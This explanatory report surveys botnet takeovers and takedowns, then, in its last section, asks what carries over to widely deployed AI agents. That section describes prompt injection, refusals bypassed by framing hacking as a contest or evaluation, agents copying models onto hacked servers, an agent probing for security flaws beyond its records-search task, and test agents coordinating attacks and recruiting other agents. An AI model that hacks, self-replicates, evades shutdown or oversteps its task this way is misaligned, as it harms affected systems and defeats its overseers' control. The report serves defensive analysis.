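The FBI tested Sekoia's commands and then used them in the United States. According to Courthouse News, it used PlugX's own code to make the malware delete the files it had created, stop running and remove itself. The Justice Department needed nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring on January 3, 2025. If each lasted the usual 14 days, together they covered 126 days. One time-limited warrant was not enough because infected computers came online at different times and the worm kept spreading.

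The American operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The FBI had counted at least 45,000 American IP addresses in contact with the server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). The deletions equal about 9% of that count, but as with Emotet, the address count probably overstates how many computers were still infected.

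Sekoia had taken only the control channel, and it did not have to obtain any secret from Mustang Panda to do so.

### Gootloader's hacked websites

In November 2026 the authorities cleaned the computers that spread the Gootloader malware rather than those of its main victims. Gootloader's operators had hacked WordPress websites and added fake legal documents to them. Visitors who downloaded these documents infected their own computers, and the operators sold access to those computers to ransomware groups.

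On November 12, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced that the FBI and its partners had removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. They also seized American domain names that criminals used to deliver and control Gootloader. The department linked Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000 each.

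Europol gave different figures for the same operation, saying that police took down 14 servers and 218 domains and cleaned 681 websites (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The numbers need not conflict, because one server can host many websites and the Justice Department may have counted only machines covered by American warrants. In a similar operation against SocGholish, malware that also spread through hacked websites, the authorities cleaned nearly 15,000 sites, according to CyberScoop's *Authorities disrupt Evil Corp’s SocGholish botnet*.

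Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The 100 cleaned servers were mostly part of the delivery system, so they are not a share of that total. The Justice Department did not announce a removal command for the infected computers. Shadowserver was working with internet providers and national response teams to find infected systems and notify their owners.

The authorities therefore took domain names and, during the cleanup, the web servers. They did not report obtaining any of the operators' keys. As with the KV routers, removing the malware did not fix whatever had let the hackers in, and officials advised WordPress users to change their passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication and install security updates. Cleaning a website protects its future visitors, but a company whose employee downloaded a fake contract in October still has to remove Gootloader from its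 own network and find out whether the operators had already sold access to it.

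## How long takeovers last

A takeover is undone only if the operators recover the same machines, as Torpig's did after ten days. If a botnet is reported dead and then reported back a few months later, the operators may instead have built a new one from other machines while the old ones stayed out of their reach. Sometimes nothing comes back, but the malware stays on the victims' computers for years because nobody can remove it remotely.

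### TrickBot's false configuration

TrickBot began in 2016 as malware for bank fraud. By 2020 it had infected more than a million computers, and its operators used it to break into companies and encrypt their files with the Ryuk and Conti ransomware. According to CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update*, some bots downloaded a new configuration file on September 21 and 22, 2020. The file gave the command server's address as 0.0.0.1, which no server can use, so bots that accepted it could no longer reach their operators through the usual channel.

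KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that someone with inside access to the botnet had sent such a command twice in ten days and added millions of fake victims to TrickBot's database. Four unnamed U.S. officials told the Washington Post that the U.S. military's Cyber Command was responsible. The officials described the operation as a way to distract TrickBot's operators for a while before the presidential election, and did not expect it to destroy the botnet.

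Bots that accepted the false address were cut off from everyone. They could not report their own addresses to a defender or receive a removal command, so TrickBot stayed on those computers. The intruder could have sent the bots to a sinkhole instead, as the German police later did with Emotet.

CrowdStrike identified almost 10,000 downloads of the false file, which SecurityWeek put at roughly 1% of infected systems. The operators restored a working configuration within 24 hours of the first attack, according to the security company Intel 471's *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020). They needed longer after the second attack and lost an unknown number of bots. The quick repair probably explains the small share, since a bot could receive the false file only if it requested a configuration while the file was on the server.

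The operators also kept access to their most valuable victims after losing bots. Intel 471 points out that they had already installed other remote-access tools on the networks they wanted to attack. Alex Holden of Hold Security told KrebsOnSecurity that they also still had passwords and other data from more than 2.7 million systems. Holden said that some of them were discussing raising ransoms from the usual 10% or so of a company's annual revenue to 100% or 150% to recoup their losses.

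### Microsoft's 120 servers

On October 12, Microsoft announced its own action against TrickBot. It had asked a U.S. court to order American hosting companies to shut down TrickBot's servers and hand over their contents. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) gives the results as of October 18:

| Servers | Identified | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| In use when the action began | 69 | 62 |
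| Added by the operators afterward | 59 | 58 |
| Total | 128 | 120 |

Microsoft returned to court for further orders as new servers appeared. It sometimes took the company less than three hours to find a server, contact the hosting company and have the server disabled. The seven original servers still running were hacked routers and similar devices, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off the owners' internet access.

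Reports from that month disagree about how well this worked. On October 14, Emotet's operators began installing TrickBot on computers Emotet had infected, and the next day Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020) said TrickBot appeared to be working again. But CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that on October 20 Intel 471 tested the servers listed in a TrickBot sample and found that none could respond. A few other servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan still worked.

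By November, Intel 471 had concluded that the operation had disrupted the servers but had not stopped the crimes. The gang was now using another program, BazarLoader, to get into companies. CrowdStrike had already counted more than a dozen confirmed ransomware cases since the first false configuration. Microsoft's figure of 94% is therefore a fair measure of the damage to TrickBot's servers, but a poor measure of how well the operation protected companies from the gang.

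The operators also changed the malware. Arsene and Tudorica (2020), in *TrickBot is Dead. Long Live TrickBot!*, describe a version from November 3 that signed its update responses, which would have made false updates harder to send. A version from November 18 no longer signed them, and Arsene and Tudorica do not explain why. This later version used hacked routers as its command servers and had a backup domain in EmerDNS, a blockchain-based naming system.

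TrickBot kept operating for more than a year. The security company Check Point saw it on more than 140,000 systems during 2021, according to The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022). American authorities charged and detained two of its programmers that year, but its leaders remained free and shut down the servers themselves on February 24, 2022. By then antivirus programs easily recognized TrickBot, and the Conti ransomware gang had recruited several of its senior members. Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot* noted that TrickBot's own campaigns had dwindled while attacks with Conti continued.

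### Emotet returns on TrickBot's machines

Emotet helped TrickBot replace its lost bots in October 2020, and TrickBot did the same for Emotet 13 months later. On November 14, 2021, at about 9:26 p.m. UTC, researchers monitoring TrickBot saw its bots try to download a file that the researchers' systems identified as Emotet. Cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021) reports that the file had been compiled 36 minutes earlier. By the next day, the new Emotet network was sending large amounts of spam, according to Unit 42.

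Emotet restarted 292 days after the police takeover. Its operators used computers that already had TrickBot, so they didn't have to send millions of emails first and wait for people to open the attachments. They had not recovered the machines from which the police uninstaller removed Emotet in April, so even an uninstaller that reached every old Emotet bot would not have prevented the restart.

The police had not deprived the operators of their source code either. Intel 471's *How the new Emotet differs from previous versions* (2021) found that much of the new program was identical to the old one and that its loader was based on code from December 2020 to January 2021, just before the takeover. But the operators had replaced the cryptography:

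| Task | Old Emotet | New Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the key that encrypts traffic | RSA | Elliptic-curve key exchange (ECDH) |
| Checking that a message is genuine | The same RSA key | A separate elliptic-curve signature key (ECDSA) |
| Botnets | Epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Epochs 4 and 5 |

The old program checked messages with an RSA key, which suggests that the police needed the operators' private key, or a captured server that held it, to make the bots accept their file. That would have given the operators a good reason to create new keys. Switching from RSA to elliptic curves would not by itself have protected them, because anyone who copies a private key can use it, whatever the algorithm.

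The new version also sent less information when it first contacted a server. A separate module then listed the programs running on the computer, and the server sent no other modules until it received that list. This may have helped the operators recognize and avoid researchers' test machines, which often run analysis tools.

### Qakbot, DanaBot and Lumma

Qakbot reappeared sooner than Emotet. Microsoft reported a small phishing campaign that began on December 11, 2023, 108 days after the FBI started removing the malware. The emails were disguised as messages from the IRS, went to hotels and similar businesses, and delivered a previously unseen version of Qakbot. As with Emotet, this was a new attempt to infect computers, and there was no sign that the operators had recovered the ones the FBI had cleaned.

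In May 2025, the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment accusing Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian, of leading the Qakbot group. According to the indictment, he and his partners largely turned to "spam bomb" attacks after the takeover. They signed up a company's employees for huge numbers of mailing lists, then posed as the company's technical staff and offered to fix the problem so that the employees would give them access to their computers. The department said these attacks continued until at least January 2025. It also moved to confiscate more than $24 million in cryptocurrency from him. If the allegations are true, Gallyamov could still supply ransomware gangs with victims after the FBI took away his botnet.

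Authorities also acted against two other malware services that month. One was DanaBot, whose operators rented it to other criminals. American prosecutors charged 16 people, and police seized DanaBot's servers. DanaBot had been largely absent for almost six months when the security company Zscaler found a new version, 669, with new command servers in November 2025.

Lumma, which copied passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from victims' computers, recovered faster. Microsoft had found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months, and used a court order to seize or block about 2,300 of its domains. On May 19, the Department of Justice seized two domains that Lumma's customers used to log in. The operators announced three replacements on May 20, and the department seized those on May 21. By July, the number of accounts Lumma attacked had nearly returned to its usual level, according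 to the security company Trend Micro.

Trend Micro saw a longer decline that autumn, after unknown people published what they said were the names and personal details of Lumma's main members. Many customers moved to a competing program, Vidar. By February 2026, however, the security company Bitdefender reported a new increase in Lumma infections. The domain seizures could not have stopped Lumma for long, since its operators still had their code and customers and could register more domains.

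### Operators who fought the seizure

In September 2024, the FBI disrupted Raptor Train, Flax Typhoon's network of hacked devices, by taking over its control servers and using them to send the devices commands that disabled the malware. The operators tried to keep their botnet while the takeover was under way.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the operators tried to move their bots to new servers and flooded the FBI's systems with traffic. The FBI blocked the attack and identified the new servers within hours. He said the operators then seemed to realize who they were dealing with, destroyed the new servers and abandoned the botnet. This is the only detailed account, and Wray was describing his own agency's success.

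Raptor Train's operators had to keep infecting devices to maintain the botnet's size, because most of its malware did not survive a restart. Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the network company Lumen, estimated that a device stayed in the botnet for about 17 days on average. The operators would have lost many of their bots during an interruption of a few weeks, even without the FBI's commands.

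The same feature makes such a botnet easy to rebuild, because the vulnerable devices are still there. Two days after a judge approved the KV botnet warrant in December 2023, Black Lotus Labs saw its operators begin a three-day effort to reinfect routers. About 3,000 devices, most of them NetGear models, contacted the operators' server during that time. Lumen blocked the operators' servers on its own network, and the botnet soon went quiet. But in November 2024, the company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was again building a network from old Cisco and NetGear routers.

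### A million machines still infected after six years

Conficker shows how long machines can stay infected after an operator loses control of them. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used sinkhole records from 2009 to 2014 to compare how infections rose and declined in 62 countries. They counted IP addresses by the hour and adjusted the counts for the number of internet users in each country.

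Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the Conficker Working Group began blocking the operator's domain names. Infections fell more slowly than the number of computers running Windows XP, the old system where many of them occurred. Replacing old computers at the normal rate should have reduced infections faster, so the remaining victims probably replaced or updated their machines less often than other people.

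Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the speed of cleanup. Differences in computer infrastructure and in the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. Some internet providers may have thought a botnet without an operator was not worth calling customers about. But the study also found GameOver Zeus infections on some networks with Conficker, which suggests that an old, harmless infection can be a sign that a computer is vulnerable to new ones.

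Someone must run the sinkhole for as long as infected machines remain. If nobody renews the domain names, another group can buy them, as Turla did with Andromeda's. CrowdStrike captured Sality only three months ago, so it is too early to tell how many of the botnet's 15,000 machines will still be infected when the people who now control them lose interest.

### What happened to attacks after police seized the sellers' websites

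The number of surviving bots does not measure how much crime a takedown prevents. The best evidence on that comes from police seizures of "booters", websites where customers pay to flood someone else's website or connection with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied two rounds of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023, by comparing records of millions of attacks with data on visits to booters and discussions among their users.

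More than half the websites seized in the first round came back at new addresses, typically within a day. All those seized in the second round came back, typically within two days. But the new addresses attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, because customers had to find the sites again and decide whether to trust them.

The first round of seizures reduced attacks worldwide by an estimated 20 to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. The second had little measurable effect. Because the worldwide total fell after the first round, those seizures must have briefly prevented some attacks, not just moved them to competing booters.

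The police seized the booters' websites but left much of the equipment that produced the attacks, so the result can't be applied directly to Emotet or Qakbot, where the authorities removed the malware itself. It does show why how quickly a service returns is a poor guide to the harm prevented, since a website that is back in a day may still have lost most of its customers.

### Do takedowns only move the crime elsewhere?

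The case against takedowns is that criminals replace what they lose and learn from the experience. Jason Passwaters of Intel 471 argued after the TrickBot operations that a failed takedown helps the criminals: "You're teaching them where the weaknesses in their armor are." He thought only a "killing blow" would have a long-term effect. His company recommended arresting the main operators and cleaning infected machines on a large scale. French police had carried out such a cleanup in 2019, when they replaced the Retadup worm's server with one that made the malware delete itself from some 850,000 computers.

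Emotet's new keys and TrickBot's signed updates support Passwaters's view that operators learn, but they do not always do so. TrickBot's operators dropped the signatures two weeks later, and Levashov never fixed the weakness in Kelihos's peer lists. Changing a large botnet takes work and can break it, so an operator who is still making money may delay the change.

Takedowns also force operators to spend time and money rebuilding. Microsoft said that TrickBot's operators were setting up servers instead of starting new attacks. Outsiders can't easily check this, and IBM's *Trickbot rising* later judged that the gang had recovered. The gang had the money to rebuild, since Hold Security estimated that it invested more than $20 million in its operations in 2021. A smaller group might not have survived the same losses.

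A stronger argument is that even a temporary takeover spares some victims. Emotet sent no spam for 292 days, and a company that would have opened one of its attachments in March 2021 did not get Emotet that month. Some criminals who had bought access from Emotet will have gone to another supplier, so the takeover prevented fewer attacks than Emotet would have carried out. But the benefit would be zero only if other suppliers found enough additional victims to replace all the ones Emotet lost, and the decline in booter attacks suggests that this does not happen immediately.

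Takedowns can expose the operators as well. Qakbot's administrators lost financial records along with their botnet, and the Justice Department later brought charges and seized more money. Many suspects live in Russia, where American police can't arrest them, but they have to avoid traveling to countries that would arrest them. Lumma declined for longer after suspects' names were published than after it lost 2,300 domains.

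Both sides can therefore be right about the same operation. A takedown that leaves the operators free will probably not end their careers, but it can still protect many people for several months. Whether it is worth doing depends on its cost and any risk to victims' computers, not only on whether the malware's name appears in the news again.

### Which captures lasted

The table compares what happened to the old machines with what the operators did next.

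| Takeover | Machines in the old botnet | Operators afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Torpig, 2009 | Recovered by the operators after 10 days | Continued as before |
| Conficker A and B, 2009 | Isolated, many for years | Sent an update to Conficker C in April 2009 |
| Kelihos, March 2012 | Isolated | Launched a new version within hours |
| TrickBot, September 2020 | About 1% downloaded the false file | Restored the configuration within 24 hours |
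| Emotet, 2021 | Cleaned if they received the police file | Built a new botnet after 292 days |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Cleaned if they received the FBI's file | Used a new version after 108 days |
| Raptor Train, 2024 | Received commands that disabled the malware | Abandoned the botnet, according to the FBI |

Operators rarely recovered old machines when the takers had closed every route to the bots at the same time. Torpig's operators could still reach their bots through Mebroot's server, and TrickBot's could do so through the servers from which the bots fetched their configuration. Emotet's operators had no route left to the bots that had installed the police file. Signed orders did not determine the outcome. They stopped defenders from cleaning Conficker's machines, but defenders still kept its operator out of versions A and B by blocking the domain names.

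Technical capture alone did not stop the same people from starting again. Kelihos came back after each takedown until police arrested Levashov in 2017, and it has had no known successor since. This fits Passwaters's view that arrests matter most, but it is only one case. TrickBot survived the arrest of two programmers because its leaders were still free.

Some captures may also have lasted because nobody was trying to reverse them. Mustang Panda had apparently abandoned PlugX before Sekoia bought its address, and the Rendon Group doubted that Conficker's operator had tried very hard to regain control. A sinkhole that holds an abandoned botnet for five years has not had to withstand an attack, so its long life is weak evidence that the same method would work against a determined operator.

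The sample of takeovers is small and not random. Police and companies tend to act when they have found a weakness, and they announce the operations that work. They also choose the measure of success, such as the share of servers disabled or the number of IP addresses contacting the sinkhole, and often they alone have the data. A botnet operator who recovers some of the bots has no reason to announce it.

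## What carries over to widely deployed AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as writing code, answering email or searching the web. The botnet record suggests an argument that somebody could seize such agents in large numbers:

1. Wide distribution puts copies within an adversary's reach.
2. Identical copies share the same flaws.
3. Every copy has to accept orders or updates from somewhere.
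4. One flaw or one stolen key can therefore yield many copies.

Incidents in 2026 support the first three steps. The fourth holds only for some agents, depending on what the copies have in common and who else can switch them off.

### The odds of losing one copy

If an adversary has a 0.1% chance of gaining control of each copy of an agent, independently of the others, the chance of gaining control of at least one of n copies is 1 − 0.999^n. This is 63% for 1,000 copies and over 99% for 5,000.

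On the same assumptions, the adversary would get on average one copy out of 1,000, or five out of 5,000. But the chance of getting all 1,000 this way is 0.001^1,000, or 1 in 10^3,000.

The 0.1% figure is only an illustration. Anyone can download an open-source agent or subscribe to a commercial one, so getting the program takes no luck. The figure makes more sense for copies that belong to someone else and can access the owner's files and passwords.

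The assumption that the copies are independent matters more. If they all share one flaw, and the adversary has a 0.1% chance of finding it, the average loss is still one copy out of 1,000, but the adversary gets either all of the copies or none. An owner who has lost no copies so far can't easily tell which situation applies, because even if the copies are independent, there is a 37% chance of losing none out of 1,000.

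### From one copy to the rest

The table shows what an adversary who has obtained one of 5,000 copies of an agent could do to the others. Its entries are inferences from the botnet cases.

| What the copies have in common | What one copy gives the adversary |
|---|---|
| Only a public key for checking signed orders | No way to send orders to the other copies |
| A secret key or password stored in each copy | Orders that all 5,000 accept |
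| A flaw that outsiders can exploit over the network | Access to every copy that is online, reachable and unpatched |
| A model that responds badly to certain text | Influence over the copies that read the text, with uncertain results |

Two coding agents show that copies of the same agent share flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, reports a warning from the company Pillar Security that the developers of OpenCode, an open-source agent, had fixed a critical flaw without announcing it. The flaw let attackers run their own code, and people with the old version did not know they were at risk. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026) lists several serious flaws in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, that attackers could use to run code on developers' machines and reach their passwords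 and keys. Some were still unfixed in April 2026.

A shared flaw rarely exposes every copy of an agent, since some owners will have updated it and others will have put it behind a firewall. Copies may also use different models. OpenCode, for example, works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a weakness in one company's model would affect only some OpenCode users.

### What an outsider could control on Moltbook

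Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers got into Moltbook's database in January 2026 within minutes of starting to look. The website's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a key to the database. Such a key is normally harmless because the database's rules limit what each visitor can see. Moltbook's founder, who said AI had written all of the site's code, had not set up those rules. According to Fortune (2026), anyone who found the key could read and change almost everything.

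The database held access tokens for about 1.5 million agents. A token is an agent's proof of identity, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that an attacker with one could edit or delete the agent's posts. Wiz also found 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to the agents' OpenAI accounts.

An outsider could therefore have taken over any account on Moltbook, but that is not the same as taking over the agent behind it. The tokens worked on Moltbook, and nothing in Wiz's report suggests that the site ran the agents' models or could send them software. To change what an agent did elsewhere, the outsider would have had to plant text in a post and hope the agent acted on it. Wiz rewrote a live post, which confirmed that planting text was possible. The OpenAI keys were more directly useful because they could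 be used without Moltbook.

Like the address counts for botnets, the figure of 1.5 million accounts is also a poor measure of how many separate systems an attacker could have reached. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook had closed the last gap by 01:00 the next day. The first repair protected the tokens but left posts open to editing for another hour and a quarter. SiliconANGLE (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data beforehand. The repair was quick because one maintainer could protect every account by changing one database, which nobody could do for Conficker's victims.

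### A tampered update and stolen keys

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and an extension lets developers use it inside their code editor. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace delivered a version of the extension that Anthropic had not made. Someone had broken into the marketplace and inserted 66 lines before the genuine code.

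Those lines added the attacker's key to the computer's list of accepted login keys, tried to open a connection the attacker could enter through, and set the program to start again later. They also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names of settings that probably held passwords, but not the passwords themselves. According to Cursor, at most 5,000 users installed the extension in about 11 hours. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, the group that disclosed the attack, said that anyone whose Claude Code updated automatically could have received it.

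This supports the third step of the argument. The machines contacted the marketplace for an update, just as Emotet's bots fetched the police file, so the attacker did not need to find 5,000 machines or a separate flaw in each. If the editor had accepted only files signed by Anthropic, breaking into the marketplace would presumably not have been enough.

The attack still fell far short of controlling 5,000 agents. The attacker could log in only if the computer's remote login service was running, and on most macOS and Windows machines the extension lacked the rights to turn it on. Nobody has reported any further malware. The inserted code targeted the computer and, as far as is known, did not change how the agent behaved. Someone who could log in could probably have changed the agent's behavior next, or used its passwords without involving the agent.

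Earlier that month, intruders had broken into OpenCode Console, an online service where some OpenCode users store the keys to their AI accounts. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that 1.4% of users were affected. Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* (2026) reports that some of them found hundreds of dollars in unauthorized charges, and a few found more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the intruders had obtained.

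These keys let a thief use a model at the owner's expense, but they don't give the thief control of the owner's agent. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes what a criminal might do with such access. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in summer 2026 the decoy captured the instructions of a malicious agent that looked for other people's models and used them to plan its attacks. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools, some of them for managing botnets. The decoy did not run the tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was designed to do but not how well it would have worked.

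### Orders in the text that agents read

A bot takes its orders through a control channel, which digital signatures can protect. An AI agent also reads web pages, emails and other people's posts as part of its work, none of which its owner has signed. If an outsider plants instructions in that material, the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. Signing the agent's updates does not prevent this attack, which is known as prompt injection.

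The outsider doesn't need a key or a server for this, but can't be sure that the agent will obey. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave several models direct orders to break into test servers. One of them, Qwen3.5-122B, refused in 77 of 124 runs in the first series of tests, 0 of 114 in the second, and 327 of 421 in the third. Describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could get around the refusals. The agent Symantec captured used a similar trick, presenting password theft as ordinary software development.

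A bot checks an order's signature to verify the sender and obeys any order that came with the right key. A model's refusal depends on the order's content and wording, so an agent might reject a harmful order that came with the right key but accept one from a stranger who phrased it well.

Copies of a model could also share a vulnerability to particular wording. An adversary with one copy could test different texts in private until one worked reliably, then post it where other copies would read it. This is an inference, but Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of part of it by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, in which a planted text spread by itself from one AI application to another.

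An agent's judgment could also hinder a rescue. Emotet's bots installed the file police sent because it arrived in the right form. An agent that unexpectedly received an order to delete itself might treat the order as an attack, often correctly. Owners therefore need ways to stop an agent without its agreement, such as ending its process or canceling its keys.

### AI that spreads by itself

Agents might also spread without permission, in which case defenders rather than attackers would be trying to take them over. In 2024, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat, which it called rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR, argues that shutting down servers would no longer work against a system that could reliably copy itself, because it could spread around the world and hide. The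 paper judged that models at the time still fell well short of this ability.

Nine months later, Air and colleagues showed that models could carry out the whole process in a test. The agent found a flaw in a web application, obtained login details for the server, copied a model and its supporting software there, and started the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because they had no access to their own.

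The team also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine.

A copy like this would be harder to take over than most bots. It carries its own model and instructions, so it does not need a command server, and defenders would have no domain name to redirect. If it had no operator, cutting off outside control would achieve little. It could also change its methods. The copies in this experiment chose their own ways of transferring files and were each set up differently, whereas Sality's operator left the network open to unauthenticated peers for 14 years.

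Agents sometimes look for another route when something blocks them, even when nobody has asked them to hack. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s and began testing for security flaws when it ran into obstacles. A spreading agent might likewise come up with a route that its developer never planned. Defenders worked out all of GameOver Zeus's backup channels in advance, but they could not do that for such an agent.

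The agent's task was much easier in the experiment than it would be on the open internet. Each server had one simple flaw and no defenses, and stored the login details where the agent could find them. Air and colleagues also told the agent which machine to attack. They expect finding suitable machines to be the main difficulty, because the copy needs a powerful graphics processor and, for the largest model tested, about 119 GB of disk space. The routers and TV boxes that made up Mirai and Kimwolf could not run the copy.

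Repeated attempts could make up for a low success rate. If each step of a three-step attack works a third of the time, an agent that gets one try at each step has only about a 4% chance of completing the attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm that researchers released into an isolated network. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm's copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack succeeded.

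### Does every copy have to be stopped?

Air and colleagues write that defenders would have to disable every copy of a spreading agent. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach a different conclusion with a mathematical model borrowed from biology. They assume that N agents work together to add more agents to the group, by breaking into computers or recruiting agents that are already running. In each period the group succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and meanwhile a fraction μ of the agents is lost, for example because somebody shuts them down or cancels their keys. The expected change in one period is

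N × (κ p(N) − μ).

The group grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents work alone, their chance of success does not depend on how many there are, so the size of the group makes no difference. If they share what they find, a larger group succeeds more often, and there is a critical size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

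Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a test group of N_ref agents, and β describes how much agents gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, μ/κ is 20% and β is 0.035, which gives a critical size of about 463. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the group shrink and might wrongly conclude that a group of any size would be safe.

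The formula suggests that the rate at which defenders remove agents, μ, matters a great deal. Doubling μ in this example raises the critical size from 463 to about 1.7 million. Reducing the group once is less effective. If defenders stop 600 of 1,000 running agents, the remaining 400 are below the threshold, but they would still add about 98% as many agents as they lost. The group would shrink very slowly, and a small improvement in the agents' methods could reverse the decline.

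These numbers only illustrate how the model behaves. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers the critical size from 463 to about 86, and nobody has measured β for agents that add other agents. The model also assumes that suitable computers never run out and that larger groups are no easier to detect, and both assumptions favor the agents. Crawley and Tanaka say the model does not show whether any existing group is near the threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring the effect at each step.

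The two papers may both be right, but about different agents. If one copy can find new machines on its own faster than defenders remove copies, a single survivor can restart the spread, just as one overlooked domain name was enough for Conficker's operator. If the agents depend on each other's help, defenders can miss some and still succeed.

### The dispute over an AI botnet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that security specialists were divided. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. But Numa Dhamani of iVerify said the internet has too many different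 networks and technologies for a single takeover.

Amodei's warning seemed to draw on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a pre-release hacking test. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems to share flaws they had found and coordinate their attacks, and they recruited other agents that were already running. That makes it the closest case so far to agents taking over other agents, although it began inside one company's network.

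In October OpenAI told more than 100 organizations that its agents might have entered their systems during tests. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, who helped investigate a separate set of cases, called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". The agents mostly used stolen passwords and exposed keys, so changing passwords and installing patches would have stopped many of them.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, raised the objection most relevant to takeovers. A botnet costs its operator little to run, but a swarm of agents needs models and computing power, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off, and if it uses a free one, the attacker has to pay for the computers.

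The point about commercial models is strong, because canceling a key stops an agent without anyone having to find the machine it runs on. The point about cost is weaker, because the agent Symantec captured was designed to use models other people were paying for, and the copies made by Air and colleagues ran on the machines they had broken into.

### Countermeasures on a global scale

If agents spread worldwide, a government might consider drastic measures. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer examined three that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system.

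None of these options looks reliable, according to iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a news summary of the paper. Other countries could mistake the explosion for the start of a nuclear war. Shutting down the 13 root servers of the domain name system would not immediately stop machines that contact each other by IP address, as Emotet and Sality did. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean cutting more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 submarine cables.

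The proposed AI tools resemble the worms that people once wrote to fight other worms. One proposal, "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and compete with a rogue AI for computing power. Another would hunt down the rogue AI and destroy it. According to the summary, a more capable AI might outmaneuver the vermin, and the hunter would need a dangerous degree of independence. A simpler risk is that such a program would overload networks, as Welchia did.

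Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, so the paper doesn't provide evidence against the methods that worked on botnets, such as seizing servers or asking hosting companies to disconnect them. Those methods require defenders to identify the threat. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their first needs was to attribute the attack correctly, because the attribution would affect how other countries responded.

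### Owners, providers and what a seized agent holds

Most deployed agents are not rogue, and their owners would want them back if somebody seized them. An owner can agree in advance to let the developer repair or stop the agent, which removes much of the legal difficulty that held back the Kraken and Torpig researchers. Anthropic replaced the tampered extension with a clean version within about a day, without needing a warrant.

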